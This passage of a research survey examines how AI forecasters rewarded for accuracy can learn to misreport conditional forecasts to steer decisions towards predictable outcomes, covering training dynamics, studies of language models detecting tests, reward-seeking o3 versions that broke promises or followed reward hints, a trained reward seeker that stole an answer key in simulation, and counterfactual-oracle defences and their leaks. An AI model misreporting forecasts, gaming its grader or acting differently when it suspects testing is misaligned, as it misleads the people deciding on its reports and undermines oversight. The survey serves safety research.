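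Treutlein and Hudson prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a report is best with the outcome taken as given exactly when it is a fixed point. Under mild conditions, small updates that start near a fixed point converge to it if the report's influence on the outcome there is weaker than one for one. If training on the average of all past cases settles, it also does so at a fixed point.

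They get a similar result for learners with "no regret", meaning that their average score eventually matches that of the best possible rival. Such learners become accurate if the rival's forecasts are scored against the outcomes that the learner's own reports brought about. If each rival's forecasts are instead scored against the outcomes those forecasts would have caused, the learner has to find the report that scores best, even if it is inaccurate.

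Dividing the influence among many forecasters also reduces the error. Suppose ten forecasters each maximise their own Brier score, and the event responds to the average of their reports. In the same example, they would all report about 60.4% and be wrong by 0.3 points, whereas a single forecaster would be wrong by 5.25 points.

The fixed-point result has two limits. First, there may be no fixed point. In Hudson's intensive care example, the unit gives extra care only to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Since that care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%, no plain forecast for these patients is accurate, and under gradient descent the forecast would swing back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that found the best-scoring forecast would give exactly 70%. These patients would then get no extra care, and 90% of them would die.

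Second, the result covers a single forecast of a single event. With conditional forecasts, a stop-gradient leads to accuracy only for actions that the decision maker takes. In the A/B example, the updates can converge to honest forecasts or to forecasts that wrongly leave A below 0.25. Similarly, Treutlein and Hudson say that when an event has several fixed points, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which one the predictor reaches. They count this as a safety advantage because the predictor isn't choosing the fixed point for its own ends.

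### Drifting towards the predictable outcome

A learner can drift towards more predictable outcomes even if it assumes that its forecasts have no effect. A commenter on Maxwell's post about the Predict-O-Matic gave a small model of this. Each round ends in either red or blue. A forecast of red comes true 99% of the time, and a forecast of blue always comes true. The machine assumes that the chance of red is constant, estimates it from past rounds, and forecasts red with that probability.

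Suppose the machine forecasts red half the time. Red then happens in 49.5% of rounds, so the estimate falls to 49.5%. The machine now forecasts red slightly less often, which makes red slightly less frequent, and the estimate falls again. The estimate stops changing only at zero, so in the long run the machine always forecasts blue and is always right. Its influence on the outcome shaped what it learned, although it did not know about that influence and never compared the two forecasts or considered what they might cause.

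The drift can be extremely slow, however. If developers refit the machine on only the latest large batch of rounds, the share of red forecasts halves about every 69 refits. If the machine instead gives every past round equal weight, as the commenter's version does, each new round moves the estimate less than the one before. The record must then grow by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰ for the share to halve, which will never happen. With a stronger influence, such that forecasts of red came true only half the time, the share would halve whenever the record grew fourfold.

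This model's result matches the stop-gradient result, because the machine treats outcomes as given and settles at the only fixed point. If red always followed a forecast of red, every share would be a fixed point, and where the machine settled would depend largely on chance in the early rounds.

### Rewarding the score itself

In reinforcement learning, a predictor tries various reports, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely, whether they scored well by being accurate or by changing the decision. Treutlein and Hudson point out that two standard methods, policy gradient and Q-learning, therefore lead to the best-scoring report and not to a fixed point. Policy gradient adjusts the odds of each report directly, while Q-learning estimates each report's average score and picks the report with the highest estimate.

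In the A/B example, an honest predictor scores −0.693 every time because it gave A's success and failure equal chances. A steering predictor scores −1.386 when B succeeds and −0.288 when it fails, for an average of −0.562. After about 53 such decisions, the steering predictor's advantage would typically be two standard errors above zero, whether or not it knows why its reports score better.

The predictor does have to try them, though. If it lowers A's forecast slightly from 0.50, the decision maker still takes A and the score falls, so small experiments with A's forecast push it back towards the honest value. Starting with B's forecast is easier. While the decision maker takes A, nobody scores B's forecast, so it can drift upwards without affecting the score. Once it passes 0.50, the decision maker takes B, and the expected score is still about −0.693. Lowering both forecasts together from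 there, with A's just below B's, improves the expected score until B's forecast reaches 0.25. A predictor could follow this path by trial and error, without any plan.

Reinforcement learning rewards steering only if the forecasts affect what happens. FutureWorld, for example, trains models on unresolved questions, but honest forecasts still earn the most reward as long as nobody acts on them.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to account for a model's influence when training it. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* gives the example of a retailer that uses a model to set prices. In the example, the retailer sells 20 units at a price of 10, and sales fall by four units each time the price rises by 1. If the model treats demand as fixed, a higher price always seems to bring in more money, so retraining keeps raising the price until it reaches 15 and nobody buys anything.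 A model that accounts for its effect on demand sets the price at 7.5, which maximizes revenue. Research on performative prediction began with methods that ignore the response to a model and later turned to methods that include it. Including the response helps the retailer, but the same methods would teach a predictor scored on accuracy to steer.

Choosing among finished models by their record has the same effect as reinforcement learning. Suppose a company tries an honest model in one hospital and a steering model in another, and keeps whichever has the better log score after 100 decisions. The honest model scores −69.3. The steering model scores −56.2 on average, and it loses the contest only if B succeeds at least 37 times, which has less than a 1% chance. A model that sincerely underestimates A would win just as often. (If the company scored both models on the same decisions, this advantage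 would disappear.)

Selection can also act on the training method. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a developer who compares training settings by total score in live use would tend to pick settings that bypass the stop-gradient, even if every update applies it.

### Experiments with selection among learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection brings out behaviour that ordinary training does not. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and "revealed" if the learner would eventually act on it with enough capacity and training.

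In their first test, the predictor consists of two numbers, its forecasts of two quantities that vary randomly around zero. Training minimises the squared error, so the best forecast for any single round is zero for both. But if the second forecast is above 0.5, the first quantity will be zero in the next round. Keeping the second forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error but removes all the error in the first forecast. This lowers the total error in the long run if the variance of the first quantity is more than 0.25.

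Under ordinary gradient descent, the predictors almost never exploited this. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the predictors often learned to inflate the second forecast. Two numbers can't contain any understanding of how forecasts affect the world, so the selection step must have produced this behaviour.

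In the second test, a learner played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned it half a point more in the current round but lowered its reward in the next by a full point. The training objective included only the current round's reward, so the learner was supposed to defect, and under a simple policy gradient it did. When the experimenters added population-based training, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

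This happened even when replacement followed every round, which left no time for a delayed reward to count. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation explains it. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to be doing well when the selection step measures them. With a different outer method that summed rewards over a period, cooperation appeared only when the period was longer than one round. This suggests that a longer horizon can also produce cooperation.

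Q-learning sometimes failed the second test even without selection among learners. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. But this required a contrived start, with one invented memory of defecting and doing badly, and a first round treated as if it followed cooperation. Without such a start, every learner came to defect.

Both tests involve a sacrifice now for a benefit later, which short-sighted training is meant to prevent. In the A/B example, the benefit is immediate because it comes in the score for the same decision. Training a predictor to maximize only its current score would therefore not stop it from steering.

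Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users whose interests the site served well came back more often. They trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with or without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and below that selection went with less change. They built the influence on users into the simulation, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

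The remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that any later benefit of a learner's actions in one copy went to the next learner there. Learners then behaved close to normally in both tests, although small populations with replacement after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners did not noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation.

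### Updates computed through the decision

A developer can build steering into the update directly by calculating how each change in the forecasts would alter the choice of action. This requires a decision maker whose choices respond smoothly to the forecasts. Suppose she takes B with probability 1/(1 + e^(10(a − b))), where a and b are the forecasts for A and B. If the forecasts are honest, she takes A 92% of the time.

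The slope of the expected score now has one part that rewards accuracy and another that rewards shifting the choice towards the action that scores better. When the forecasts are honest, the first part is zero and the second pushes A's forecast down and B's up. Small updates along this slope end with A at about 0.06 and B at about 0.35. She then takes B 95% of the time, and her chance of success falls from 48% to 26%. Without the second part, the updates would return both forecasts to the truth, because she still takes each action some of the time.

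Hudson ran a larger version of this, with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to take actions that seemed better. The models learned to forecast outcomes, and the training updates passed through the decision.

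These models became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, more so than models trained in ways meant to prevent steering. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. At that point the decision maker's utility stopped improving, whereas it kept rising with models trained against each other in a zero-sum contest. Hudson explains that the problem compounds because the worse the forecast for an action, the more the model loses if the decision maker takes it, so the updates more strongly favor forecasts that prevent that choice. The updates also work against correcting the forecast if the correction would make the action more likely.

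Changing the score from log to Brier made no major difference, and neither did training the models on historical data first. So starting with honest forecasts didn't protect the models, just as it doesn't in the A/B calculation.

In this experiment, the decision maker's rule was part of the training calculation, so every update already reflected which action a change in the forecasts would promote and how that would affect the score. The model could learn to steer without representing any of this itself, so the experiment does not show that a model can discover its role in a decision. Outside a simulation, developers would need their own model of how people respond to forecasts to train a predictor this way, so they are unlikely to do it by accident. Reinforcement learning on live scores requires no such model, so developers could much more easily reward steering by accident that way.

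In a second experiment, Hudson tested three ways to train steering out of models that had already learned it. The first removed the decision from the updates, which amounts to training on historical data. The second had each model compete against an identical copy of itself, with almost the same results. The third compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. All three reduced steering, but the third reduced it faster and by more, and the decision maker gained more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over historical training but not over the identical copy.

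Historical training may be slower because a steering model's worst forecasts are for actions that the decision maker rarely takes. In the A/B calculation, only one case in twenty would provide any evidence about A. Hudson's 2024 preprint suggested that the third method worked better because it led the decision maker to take a wider range of actions. The published version suggests instead that when two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision maker takes that action, so a neglected action is more likely to be chosen again.

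### From historical training to a decision role

Hudson's four routes to steering differ in how much the predictor has to know. Selection pressures such as population-based training or competition between firms can favour steering in a predictor that knows nothing about its role, as the two-number predictor shows. Powerful models built without gradients might have the same problem, since a stop-gradient can't protect them. But a model that searches for the report with the best expected score has to know, or at least suspect, that its reports affect the decision before it can steer.

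In the remaining case, a predictor is trained only on history and then used to make decisions. It never got a better score in training by changing an action, so training can't have reinforced steering. It might still steer by accident, if its errors happened to favour predictable actions. To steer reliably across many new decisions, it would have to infer during use that its forecasts select the action, and it would need some goal of scoring well that carried over from training. Treutlein and Hudson accept that this can happen, warning that a model may pursue a different objective on new cases even if training sets the right incentives.

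Under a strictly proper scoring rule, honest and score-seeking predictors do equally well on historical records, but small flaws in the scoring can break this tie. For example, if the log score treats any probability below one in a thousand as one in a thousand, it rewards reporting zero for an outcome with exactly that chance. The gain is only about 0.001 per question, and a predictor that simply rounded down would get it too. But the flaw still rewards departing from one's beliefs to improve the score, even on records the predictor could not have influenced. A predictor that had learned to do this as a general policy would still have to recognise its role when a doctor asked about A and B, because its training would have included no cases where its forecasts determined the treatment.

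## What language models know about their role, and whether they act on it

A predictor trained only on history has to work out its role after people start using it, but a language model can learn about that role earlier, from its training text. Even before the model is trained to forecast, that text has covered scoring rules, prediction markets and AI systems, and probably steering too, since the papers that analyse it are public. Training text can also affect a model's behaviour when the question doesn't mention it. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which models trained on a description of a chatbot could later imitate it without being shown any of its answers.

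A model that has read about hospitals using AI forecasts still has to recognise that it is advising such a hospital now. Nobody has measured exactly that ability, but researchers have measured a related one, which is telling a test from real use.

### Telling tests from real use

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In one category, models judge whether a short text comes from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for this ability with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like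 than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. They chose the wording of the questions separately for each model, because a prompt that works well on one can leave another near chance. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Recognition of tests does not fully account for these scores, because the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, and the researchers deliberately corrected for this only lightly.

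Suppose a model could tell live consultations from old records as well as it tells real use from tests. As before, one question in ten is live, and the crude lie is worth telling once the predictor is 52% sure that a question is live. If the model's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for live questions and one for old records, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 would reach 52% on about a third of live questions, and a model with 0.76 on only about 4%. These figures may be too high, because a short forecasting question probably contains fewer clues than a long transcript. A model that recognises real use would still have to learn that its forecasts decide something.

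Li and colleagues asked models directly about their situation, so their scores don't show how often models think about it unprompted. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of transcripts in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. Such remarks are much rarer in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that the task itself doesn't mention. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew where it was deployed.

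The rate also depends on what is at stake. In one of their tests, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model learned that a score above some threshold would stop OpenAI from deploying it. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased during training. There was no such increase when the rule was reversed so that a low score would block deployment. A model may therefore reason about its role mainly when its answer has consequences, as a forecast that selects a treatment does.

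High stakes can also make a model mistake a real task for a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that people probably don't yet use models for many of the riskiest tasks, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test. A forecaster that made this mistake about a dying patient would doubt that its forecasts affected any decision, so it would have less reason to steer.

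Models seem to know little about their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine tests, such as whether they gave in to pushback, and asked them to predict the results. The predictions were almost unrelated to the behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. This counts against Hubinger's suggestion that a model would predict itself with the same machinery it uses to act, since its predictions about itself should then be better than its predictions about others. But steering requires very little of this self-knowledge, because a predictor can work out how the doctor will react to its report without knowing how it usually responds to pushback itself.

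### Acting on beliefs about the grader

In several experiments, researchers changed what a model believed about its training by training it further on made-up articles, memos and textbooks written as if some false claim were true. They then looked for changes in its behaviour.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one set, Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and in the other it never does. Neither set contains a worked example. In the largest model tested, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set also made the model reason about rewards more often, from 0.5% of cases to 7.3%. Further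 training like that used for commercial models removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, but some small increases in milder reward hacking remained.

These documents described Claude's behaviour, so the models may have been imitating the description. Steering instead requires a model to use a fact about the scoring to decide what to report. Marks and colleagues came closer to showing this in 2025, using documents about what reward models (the systems that grade answers during training) score highly. Their models began to behave in the ways the documents said would score well.

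*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that result, also describes a cleaner test. Its training documents describe only what various parties want, never how an AI system responds. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the automatic grader favors one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If each copy writes in the style its grader supposedly favors, it can't be doing so to please the users. To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which model had been trained to please whom.

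They then applied it to versions of o3 saved partway through training, before any safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish without it. Here is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
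| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even without the documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, reports that the gap also appeared in a second test, about falsifying records.

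This closely resembles steering in that the late version used a belief about its scoring to decide whether to be honest, while also believing that its developers wanted honesty. But it only had to do what the grader directly rewarded. The grader in the A/B example rewards accuracy, so a predictor that only does what is directly rewarded will report 0.50 for A. To steer, the predictor must also work out that a false report about A will go unscored and will lead the decision maker to the more predictable action. The o3 experiment is evidence that training can produce the motive for steering, but it did not test this extra reasoning.

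Other work on o3 suggests that models will work to find out what earns a reward. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) describes a test in which a hint about the reward contradicts a direct instruction. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early one. It did so even when the experimenters wrote the hint in an extremely obscure programming language, and sometimes even after they told it that humans would review its reasoning. The released o3, which had undergone safety training, followed the hint less often than the late version.

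A model can also pursue rewards only when it sees a grader. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, it later broke into other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, and its reasoning showed a strong desire to score well. It appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader. They found no evidence that it cared about rewards beyond the current task, but this would not protect against steering, which can raise a model's score within a single task. The absence of a grader might protect against it. A doctor's question normally doesn't mention a score, so a model like this one might answer honestly until somebody told it about the scoring.

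### Telling a model how its answer will be used

In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the tone of companies' earnings calls from −1 to 1. The prompts were identical except that half contained one extra sentence stating that the score would later help to predict the company's share price.

With the extra sentence in the prompt, the model's scores predicted share prices better for months before October 2023, when its knowledge ended, but not for later months. Cao and colleagues conclude that telling the model the purpose led it to draw on patterns it had learned from data covering the earlier months, although it was supposed to judge only the tone of the call.

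The experiment resembles steering because a statement about how a rating would later be used changed the rating, which was supposed to depend only on the evidence. But no score was at stake for the model, and its ratings didn't determine what happened. The change was also in a direction that would help the user, whereas steering hurts the decision maker.

Judging other AI systems comes closer to a decision role, because a judge's verdict can determine what happens to the system. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges were told that low scores would lead to a model's decommissioning. In the most affected case, they marked 23.3% of a set of borderline answers as unsafe, compared with 33.1% under neutral instructions. The average drop was only about three percentage points. The judges' written reasoning never mentioned the decommissioning, so reading it would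 not have revealed the bias. These judges had nothing to gain from leniency. If they cared about the outcome at all, they cared about what happened to the other model, so the result shows that a decision role can distort reports without any scoring incentive.

In some systems, a model's stated confidence determines whether it may act without human approval. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that is rewarded with a Brier score for its stated confidence, plus a bonus when it gets approval. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of success and the human approves anything rated 80% or higher. Claiming 80% lowers its expected Brier score by (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04, so the model gains by exaggerating whenever the bonus is larger than 0.04.

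Lovén and colleagues tested their theory in 540 configurations with Best-of-N, which draws several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results confirmed all five hypotheses, and two other model families gave similar results. This selection can favour exaggerated answers even if the model has no information about the approval rule, as with the simple learners in population-based training. The incentive differs from steering because the scorer always grades the stated confidence and the motive to exaggerate comes from a separate reward for approval. In the A/B example, accuracy is the only reward.

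### Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

Developers now train language models specifically to forecast, usually on questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket. In an early method, described in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model wrote several forecasts for each question and was then trained to prefer those closer to the actual outcome. Reinforcement learning with rewards based on the Brier score has since become common.

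Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*) trained a fairly small, 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 that another system had generated. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They rewarded the model according to the Brier score of its stated probability. It saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each, because repeating them would have let it memorise the answers.

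In the version by Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, the model does its own research, with up to three web searches per question. Filters remove anything published after the forecast date. It trained on 2,113 questions and could not see the market price, since models that can see the price mostly copy it. Here are the average squared errors on new questions, where lower is better:

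| Forecaster | Turtel and colleagues | Afifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.254 |
| Best general model tested | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.189 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The two columns use different questions. Afifi and colleagues left out any question on which the market was already more than 90% sure, which made their set harder. Their model narrowly beat much larger ones, but it did slightly worse than a forecaster that always answers 50%. Training mostly improved its calibration. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128. A forecaster this poor at predicting outcomes could easily misjudge which of two actions is more predictable and promote the wrong one.

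The formula for the reward shows why past questions can't teach steering. If an event has a true chance q, a report of p earns on average

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy, and the second is the penalty for the event's unpredictability. By the time the model is given a past question, the event has already happened or not, so no report can change q. Training can therefore reduce only the first term, and honest reporting is the best way to reduce it. In the A/B example, by contrast, the report also determines which action is taken, and therefore which action's second term applies.

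As with *FutureWorld*, training on open questions doesn't change this if nobody acts on the model's forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes another model trained only on questions that resolved after it had made its forecasts, in this case to keep it from finding the answers online.

Even if people did act on the forecasts, the way training compares answers could remove the reward for steering. Afifi and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question (eight in their case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a doctor read one of eight pairs of forecasts and chose B because of a lie about A. If training graded all eight pairs on B's outcome, the pair with the lie would score no higher than an honest pair with the same forecast for B. Training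 would reward the lie only if each answer led to its own decision and outcome, as it could in a simulated hospital.

GRPO can also turn a proper scoring rule into an improper one. In its standard form, it divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the group contains two answers, 90% and 100%. The 100% answer scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so it is worse on average. After the division, however, both differences have the same size, so training favours the 100% answer because it scores better nine times out of ten. In an unguarded run with this division by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. A model that had read that its reward was the Brier score would have been wrong about what its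 training favoured.

None of these studies tests whether accuracy training makes a model seek a high score, as o3's training apparently did. Their accuracy tests couldn't show this, because honest and score-seeking forecasters do equally well on questions they can't influence. The method of Højmark and colleagues could reveal a difference. One could train two copies of a forecaster on documents that describe graders with opposite preferences, such as rounding probabilities up or down. In each copy's documents, users would want the opposite of what the grader prefers.

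### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a test of whether a language model distorts its conditional forecasts when told that they will select an action. Hudson's experiments used small networks and built the decision into the training calculation. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), simple learning programs traded in a simulated decision market that always followed the forecasts, and a lone trader learned different strategies depending on its starting settings. Neither study tests what a model does when it learns about its role from words.

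The experiment would be cheap to run. Experimenters would ask a model for the chance of recovery under treatments A and B, and give it trial results that put the odds at 50% and 25%, so that they know what an honest answer looks like. They would then add or leave out three facts:

- The decision role: a doctor will give whichever treatment the forecasts favour, and nobody will try the other.
- The scoring rule: the model will receive the log score on its forecast for the treatment given.
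- The aim: the doctor wants the patient to recover.

Including or omitting each of the three facts gives eight versions of each question. The test should measure how often the model rates B above A. Checking its accuracy on the treatment given would miss steering, because a model that steers the decision looks well calibrated. If the model rated B above A in 2% of answers without the three facts and in 10% with them, about 135 independent answers to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

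A reversal would not be enough to establish steering, since Cao and colleagues found that merely stating a purpose can change a model's answers. The experiment therefore also needs versions in which a lie about A would not pay:

| Version, with all three facts disclosed | Report for A from a model that steers for its score |
|---|---|
| As described above | Just below its report for B |
| The hospital will try both treatments and score both forecasts | 0.50 |
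| The doctor will read another system's forecasts | 0.50 |
| The person choosing wants the outcome labelled "failure" | 0.50 |
| The true odds are 90% for A and 50% for B | 0.90 |

A model that becomes more pessimistic whenever a patient's treatment is at stake would lower its report for A in most of these versions, while a model that steers the decision to improve its score would lower it only in the first. Changing the disclosed scoring rule, as in the building project example, gives another check.

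The experimenters would also want to know whether the model believed its own report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that models state in medical cases with the decisions they make about the same cases in a separate conversation. The decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities left out, though not much for the strongest models. Experimenters could similarly ask the forecaster which treatment it would choose, in a new conversation that doesn't mention scores. If it chooses A after rating B higher, it was probably misreporting.

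If the model reports honestly in every version, it may be because a score that exists only in the prompt does not motivate it. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models given a made-up betting incentive were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for models without one, a difference that was not statistically significant with nine runs each. The model may also disbelieve the story or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues put their claims in training documents for this reason, and experimenters could do the same with the facts about the doctor and the scoring. The experimenters could then test a forecaster before and after accuracy training to see whether the training made it more likely to use those facts.

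## Keeping the predictor ignorant of its role

A predictor has to know several things to steer on purpose, so developers might prevent this by withholding any one of them. They can hardly withhold the odds under each action, because they want the predictor to forecast them. But they can try to hide what the decision maker wants, that its forecasts determine which action is taken, or that the forecasts are its own.

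### Hiding some forecasts until the outcome is known

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. It works like this:

1. Someone asks a question, and the predictor submits its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast. The chance of this is small, say 1%.
3. If the draw doesn't hide the forecast, the predictor gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast and act on it.
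4. If the draw hides the forecast, nobody reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the predictor according to a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 for a hidden forecast and 0 otherwise. The predictor may know that people use its forecasts to choose actions, but they never use the ones that affect its reward. The draw that decides which forecasts are hidden must be unpredictable, because a predictor that could tell which forecasts people would read would have no reason to make those accurate. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the predictor's reward.

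Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. When people did read it, a company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from the cases where nobody read the forecast, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the ones where people did. For one company, it forecast a profit of 6, but the company earned 7.8 when people read the forecast. The only forecast that would have come true was 10.5.

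Conditional forecasts avoid this error if they affect the outcome only through the choice of action. But someone still has to choose an action when the forecasts are hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment in the hidden cases. If the doctor always chooses A in those cases, nobody scores the forecast for B. If she uses her own judgement and gives B only to the sickest patients, the predictor learns how B works in very sick patients, as it did from the hospital's old records.

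Tossing a coin in the hidden cases solves both problems. In the A/B example, a predictor that understates A then loses 0.144 whenever the coin picks A, and gains nothing because its forecast can't influence the coin. The scheme by Chen and colleagues divides the scores by the probabilities, but the scorer doesn't need to do that here because the forecasts don't affect the odds. If the draw hides 1% of forecasts, the doctor's success rate falls only from 50% to about 49.9%. However, at that rate it takes a million decisions to get 10,000 scored outcomes.

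Developers will be tempted to learn from the other 99% as well, and the predictor may expect them to. If it assigns more than about a 0.6% chance that the scorer will also grade a forecast the doctor has read, the crude lie raises its expected score, because forecasts that people read are so much more common than hidden ones. Counting each hidden case 100 times would raise that threshold to about 56%.

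### How hidden forecasts leak

Rubi and Johannes expect users to want even the answers that the draw has hidden. Suppose the doctor can't see the forecasts for a patient, so she rewords the question, asks again, and uses the second set of forecasts to choose the treatment. If the predictor understates A both times, she gives B, and the scorer grades the hidden forecasts on B's outcome. If she asks again with probability r and otherwise tosses a coin, a predictor that expects to give the same answer twice gains from the crude lie when r is above 0.35, just as it would if the draw had hidden nothing.

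Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer was hidden. But a rule against repeating questions wouldn't stop every leak, because answers to different questions are related. For example, the doctor may have read forecasts for a very similar patient the day before.

Counterfactual oracles can also undo one another's protection. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but knows that people will read the other's. The only stable forecasts are then fixed points, the self-fulfilling answers that the design was meant to avoid.

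The same thing can happen in the A/B example. Suppose the doctor consults two predictors, and when the draw hides one's forecasts, she follows the other's. If both are honest, she gives A and each expects −0.693. If both forecast just below 0.25 for A, she gives B even when one set of forecasts is hidden, so their false forecasts for A are never tested and each expects −0.562. Neither predictor can reach the better score by changing only its own forecasts, but two that reason alike could reach it together. Training wouldn't then correct them, because there would be no outcomes for A to train on. To prevent this, the doctor would have to ignore both predictors whenever the draw hides either one's forecasts.

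The training also leaves the predictor's knowledge of the real world intact. Rubi and Johannes compare the predictor to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. He knows the fight is fictional, but may still pick the answer that will impress his friends. A predictor that cares about its later scores could likewise distort the forecasts people read to get them to ask it easier questions in future. Rubi and Johannes would therefore prefer a predictor that doesn't know people will read its forecasts, although they think it would be harder to build.

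### Asking about an imaginary world

Hiding real forecasts is slow, so some designs only simulate it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a system that hides forecasts only in the imaginary world it uses for planning. Users always get an answer, but the answers are only as good as the system's model of what would happen if nobody read them.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, is developing. During training, the developers ask the system how likely an event would be if it were to output some number q, while acknowledging that it may give a different answer. The developers choose q, so the system has nothing to gain by picking a convenient number. According to the paper, getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

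Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. Once the person who asked reads the answer, that assumption is false, and the forecast may not describe what will actually happen. This is a serious problem for a manager who reads that developer B will be late and then supervises him more closely. It matters less in the A/B example, where B succeeds a quarter of the time whether or not the doctor reads the forecast.

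Heitzig instead proposes reporting a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. In his example, a startup would have a 10% chance of success if the oracle announced 10%, an 80% chance if it announced 80%, and a 90% chance if it announced 90%. One version of the rule reports the whole range from 10% to 90%. This leaves the oracle no choice to exploit, but a range that wide wouldn't help anyone choose between two startups.

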